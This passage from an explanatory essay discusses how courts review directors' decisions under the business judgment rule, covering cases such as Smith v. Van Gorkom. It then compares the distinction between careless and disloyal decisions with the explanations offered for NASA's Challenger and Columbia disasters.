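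In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs baseball team sued because its president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install floodlights. Every other major-league team played night games, and the Cubs were losing money. According to the shareholder, Wrigley thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the effect of night games on the neighbourhood. An Illinois appeals court dismissed the case because the shareholder hadn't shown fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. The judges said they weren't deciding that Wrigley was right.

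Hindsight is one reason for this restraint. In *Joy v. North* (1982), Judge Ralph Winter wrote that courts can't easily reconstruct the circumstances of a business decision years later, when a reasonable choice may look like a wild guess. He also noted that shareholders can spread their money over many companies and often want directors to take risks. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of earning $100 million and a 40% chance of losing $50 million. It is worth $40 million on average, but directors who had to pay for the losses themselves would turn it down.

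Courts still examine the directors' loyalty and good faith, and how they informed themselves. If a majority of the board stands to gain personally from a deal, the directors generally lose the presumption and may have to prove that the deal was fair to the company.

*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) shows how a board with no such conflict can lose its protection. Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, arranged to sell the company to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, 48% above the last market price. The board approved the sale at a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a twenty-minute talk by Van Gorkom. The directors had no written valuation and hadn't read the merger agreement. They didn't know that Van Gorkom had proposed the price himself, after working out what a buyer could finance.

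Delaware's Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that the directors had been grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves adequately. It left a lower court to determine what the shares had been worth, and did not itself decide that $55 was too low. The dissenting judges thought that such experienced directors, who knew the company well, could recognise a good offer quickly. Pritzker had also given them a tight deadline. But the sale was worth about $690 million, so an inquiry that raised the price by 1% would have brought shareholders nearly $7 million.

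A court that judges the process can rely on evidence from before anyone knew the outcome. But directors can stage a process, much as Shapiro described executives doing, so winning in court doesn't show that a decision was sensible. An outsider who only wants to criticise the decision, without making anyone pay damages, needn't defer to the directors as much as a judge does.

### Wrong goal or wrong procedure

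In 1986 Delaware's legislature allowed companies to protect their directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. The distinction makes sense because the two faults need different remedies. More time and a proper valuation could have helped Trans Union's board, but they would not stop a director who wanted to sell the company cheaply to himself. He would already have all the information he needed and would be using it to pursue the wrong goal.

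People drew different lessons from Challenger because they explained the decision to launch differently. If the managers were knowingly putting the schedule or a contract ahead of safety, NASA needed to change their incentives or replace them. If Vaughan is right, new managers would have learned to accept the same risks. *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics* takes up her account and recommends teaching engineers to notice troubling features of their daily work before a clear dilemma arises.

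In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam struck its wing. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that the investigators' findings echoed those on Challenger. This gives Vaughan's view some support, but less than it seems to, because she wrote a chapter of the investigators' report herself, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited*.

NASA probably needed both kinds of remedy for Challenger. It could have let people whose careers and contracts didn't depend on the schedule make the final decision on safety, but they too would have seen no pattern if they had looked only at the damaged flights. It could also have required a chart of every flight by temperature, but Thiokol's managers might then have understood the danger and still worried about losing their customer.
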